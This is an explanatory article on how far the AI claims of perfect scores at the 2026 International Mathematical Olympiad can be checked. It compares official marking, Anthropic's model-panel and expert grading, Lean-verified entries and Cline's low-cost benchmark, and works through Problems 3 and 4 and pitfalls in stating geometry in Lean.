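Companies that entered received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that solutions from its model, dots-note-3.0, went to the IMO organisers for grading.

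If so, the main objection to OpenAI's marking in 2025 doesn't apply, because the organisers have the official marking schemes. They also seem to have marked AI entries seriously, since they gave NVIDIA's official entry fewer points than the system had given itself.

The IMO does not seem to have publicly confirmed either perfect score, as its president confirmed Google's score in 2025. The IMO (2026) problems page doesn't mention AI entries, and AFP attributes the scores to the companies. There is even less evidence for the score of Huawei's system, Celia, because AFP's report includes nothing from Huawei about who marked its solutions.

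In the South China Morning Post article *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Richard Chen (2026) credits only Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, with the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei announced its own perfect score the same week. AFP quotes Xiaohongshu as claiming that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging.

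By August the developers had released a related model as a preview that anyone may download and use commercially, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). But running it produces new proofs, and a reader can learn little from them about the ones the organisers marked. Running it on the 2026 problems is also a weaker test than the contest, because Evan Chen had published solutions in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) by July 17, and a model whose training ended later could have learned from them.

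### Twenty-four solutions, six of them read by experts

Anthropic did not use the organisers' marks for Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published eight days after the exam, the company asked the model to solve each problem with a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model had no tools and could write up to 256,000 tokens per attempt. It produced four independent solutions to each problem, 24 in all.

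A language model wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against public solutions. Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, then judged every solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts also marked the first solution in the packet for each problem and gave 7 points to each of the six.

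Fixing in advance which solution would be graded removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 results. Nobody could read four solutions and send the experts the best one, so the 42 points are a fair sample of what the model writes. The protocol Myers had proposed in 2025 leaves the choice to the system, but a fixed rule prevents such selection just as well.

The rule for unfinished attempts was more generous. If the model ran out of tokens, Anthropic had it try again with less thinking, whereas a student who runs out of time gets no second attempt. One of the solutions came from such a retry. Anthropic does not report whether it was among the six that the experts marked. If it was, counting the first attempt as a blank script would have reduced the score to 35.

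The experts' marks partly support the panel's verdicts. If the panel had wrongly accepted one of the 24 solutions, there is a three in four chance that the experts would not have seen it, because they saw only one of the four solutions to each problem. The panel's unanimity is also limited evidence, because two of the judges came from the same company as the model they were judging and may share its weaknesses.

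Even if all 24 proofs are correct, four successes on a problem don't show that the model nearly always solves it, because a model that succeeds 47% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. The 24 successes together are stronger evidence. If the model had the same chance of success on every problem, a rate below 88% would give it less than about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. But the problems were not equally hard, so its rate on the hardest could be lower.

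Anthropic doesn't name the experts or link to the solutions in the card. Readers can run the model again and have someone mark its new solutions, but they have to take the company's word about the original ones.

### A gap that is easy to miss

Problem 4 shows what the people and models reading these solutions had to watch for. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle, and both players know an angle θ. Mulan repeatedly cuts the triangle in a straight line from a corner to the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws away one of the two pieces each time. Mulan wins if the triangle ever has an angle of exactly θ. Contestants had to find every θ for which she can force a win.

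The answer is 180° divided by any whole number from 2 upwards, so 90°, 60°, 45° and so on. If θ = 45°, Mulan first makes a cut that meets the opposite side at 45°. Shan-Yu has to throw away the piece with that angle, leaving one with a 135° angle. Mulan cuts 45° off this angle, and he has to keep the piece with the remaining 90°. Her next cut halves the right angle, so both pieces have a 45° angle and she wins.

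For other values of θ, Shan-Yu starts with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ, and he can always keep a piece with the same property. If both pieces had an angle that was a multiple of θ, those two angles would have to be new, because none of the old angles is a multiple. Two new angles, one from each piece, either add up to 180° or have a sum or difference equal to an angle of the old triangle. So either 180° or an old angle would be a multiple of θ, which is impossible.

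The argument for Mulan has a gap. If the triangle is equilateral, any cut meets the opposite side at an angle between 60° and 120°, so she can't begin with 45°. She first has to cut 45° off a corner, which leaves Shan-Yu a piece with a 15° angle, and then the plan works.

A solution that omitted this case would still have the correct answer and the main idea. A coordinator who noticed the omission would have to decide how many points to deduct, and a model grader might miss it if its rubric doesn't mention the case. In Lean, the solver would have to prove that the side has a point where the cut makes the required angle. An equilateral triangle has no such point, so the kernel could not accept the proof until the solver handled that case separately.

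### What a perfect score in Lean leaves to read

To confirm a score of 42 in Lean, a reader needs six files that the kernel accepts, six statements that match the exam paper, and acceptable answers to Problems 3, 4 and 5, since the other three only ask for proofs. AFP reports Axiom's total from Das's LinkedIn post but doesn't describe the files or how the system received the problems.

In research, people give Axiom's system, AxiomProver, a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If it did the same with the olympiad problems, it wrote the formal statements that it then proved, and a reader would have to compare each one with the exam paper to check that they match.

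Problem 2, the geometry problem, concerns a triangle, the midpoints of two sides, two points inside certain smaller triangles, and the centre of a circle. In the two previous years, the best-known Lean entries had left geometry to separate engines. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver had already managed without one on the 2025 Putnam.

There are several ways to state plane geometry in Lean, as Google explains in its notes on formal-imo. One way to define "strictly inside a triangle" is the following:

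```lean
def StrictlyInside (P A B C : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)) : Prop :=
  ∃ u v w : ℝ, 0 < u ∧ 0 < v ∧ 0 < w ∧ u + v + w = 1 ∧
    P = u • A + v • B + w • C
```

This makes P a weighted average of the three corners, with a positive weight on each. If a translator wrote `0 ≤ w` instead of `0 < w`, P could also lie on the side AB, and the theorem would cover cases that the exam paper excludes. The statement also needs the condition that A, B and C are not on one line, because the definition works as intended only if they form a triangle.

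A mistake with the letters could be worse. If M is the midpoint of AB, the line from C to M divides triangle ABC into AMC and MBC, and no point is strictly inside both. If a translator mixed up two triangles and required a point to be inside both halves, the assumptions would contradict each other. In Lean anything follows from a contradiction, so the system could prove the required conclusion without doing any geometry, and the kernel would accept the proof.

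A person also has to read the answers to check that they give what the question asked for. Problem 3 is a game in which Liu Bang and Xiang Yu mark points on a stick, cut it there and take turns choosing pieces. Contestants had to find the greatest length that Liu can guarantee himself, as a formula in a whole number n. A solver could try to fill the blank with "the least upper bound of the lengths Liu can guarantee". It would still have to prove that Liu can guarantee the bound itself, because a set of real numbers can have a least upper bound but no greatest member. The numbers below 1, for example, have 1 as their least upper bound but don't include it. But the solver wouldn't have to find the bound's value, which was the point of the question.

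In Problem 4, a reviewer could accept either "180° divided by a whole number from 2 upwards" or "every angle below 180° that goes into 180° a whole number of times". The statement is harder to review than the answer because it has to define the game, including what it means for Mulan to win "in finitely many steps". That could mean that every game ends, or that some fixed number of cuts is always enough. The two readings have the same answer here, because Mulan needs fewer than 2n cuts when θ is 180° divided by n, but a reviewer has to know some of the mathematics to see this.

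Once somebody has done this reading, checking the proofs takes very little work. Axiom Math's earlier release, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, gives the Lean source of each solution and the time and computing it took. AxiomProver needed 110 minutes and 7 million tokens to produce a 652-line proof for the first problem. Claude Opus 5 could write at most about 6 million tokens across all 24 of its accepted olympiad solutions. The contests differ and the companies may count tokens differently, but the comparison suggests that finding a formal proof can take much more work than writing one in prose.

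*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service from Axiom that verifies Lean proofs, so readers don't have to install Lean. But anyone who uses it to check Axiom's own proofs has to trust Axiom's servers. A sceptic would do better to run Comparator on another computer.

### Gold for 12 cents

The cheapest claim to a gold medal came from Cline, which makes a coding tool. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), eight models wrote solutions to the 2026 problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked them without knowing which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders also had reference solutions, including some in Lean. A Lean reference shows that the theorem is true, but the graders still had to judge whether each model's own argument worked.

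| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |

DeepSeek's 30 points are one more than the gold boundary, but it completely solved only three problems. The other nine points are partial credit from model graders, which are much less reliable at judging incomplete solutions than complete ones. Olympiad markers usually give at most 2 points for an unsolved problem. With 2 points for each of its three unfinished problems, DeepSeek would have had 27, enough for silver. With no partial credit, as in Lean, it would have had 21 points and a bronze medal. Two other models in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, also reached 30 with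 only three complete solutions.

Cline also ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. The price covers only the best run, so the 12 cents in the title is the cost of generating one successful set of solutions and excludes the other attempts.

Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's test and 42 in Das's. Cline's way of choosing the best score should have helped the model, so it can't explain the lower total. The model may have written weaker proofs for Cline, or Das's marking may have been more lenient. Cline published the solutions, so a mathematician could read Kimi's attempts at Problems 2 and 6 and decide whether 4 and 3 points were fair. AFP's account of Das's test doesn't describe the marking.

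### The same 42 points

A perfect score is strong evidence for a gold medal, because it leaves 13 points to spare. Even if one of the six proofs were worthless, the total would be 35, still enough for gold. Google and OpenAI had no margin in 2025. The claim to a perfect score is less secure, because it fails if a marker finds a small error in any proof.

The contest can no longer rank the best systems, since two systems with 42 points may differ greatly in how often they would repeat that score or how much computing they need. Das concluded that frontier AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". That seems right for the top systems, but the evidence for their scores varies a lot.

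| Entry | What a reader can check | Main cost | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia and dots-note-3.0 | New proofs from a preview of the dots model | Running the model and marking its proofs | The companies, for the scores and the organisers' part in them |
| Claude Opus 5 | New proofs from the same model | Running the model and marking its proofs | Anthropic, its unnamed experts and, for 18 solutions, the panel |
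| GPT-5.6 Sol in Cline's test | The published solutions | An expert's time to read six proofs | Cline, for how it ran the test |
| A Lean entry with public files | The proofs themselves | A little computing, plus time to read six statements and three answers | Lean, the checking tool and whoever compared the statements |

Lean still matters when prose systems score just as well, because its proofs can be checked without graders. A new set of prose solutions can cost only a few dollars to produce, but a careful expert may need hours to mark it, and the next set will take just as much reading. Checking a thousand more Lean proofs of the same six theorems would take only computing time. The official entries had the best controls on the time limit and the ban on human help, although the public has only the companies' reports of the outcome.

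### Research results

The choice between Lean and expert readers matters more in research, where there may be no known solution to compare with and few people able to follow the argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, according to Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), and only part of the release had been checked in Lean. The rest needs expert readers, as do answers to First Proof, a set of previously unpublished research questions. Such reading is slow. A team that generated candidate proofs for all the First Proof questions had fully verified only its answer to Problem 4 when it reported them. Lean can reduce the reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a release in which someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead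 of 249 pages. But research proofs also build on earlier papers, and Axiom Math describes several of its results as verified in Lean "assuming existing literature". An error in that literature could undermine them. While formalizing a published proof about finite groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion the proof relied on, although other proofs of the theorem remain valid.
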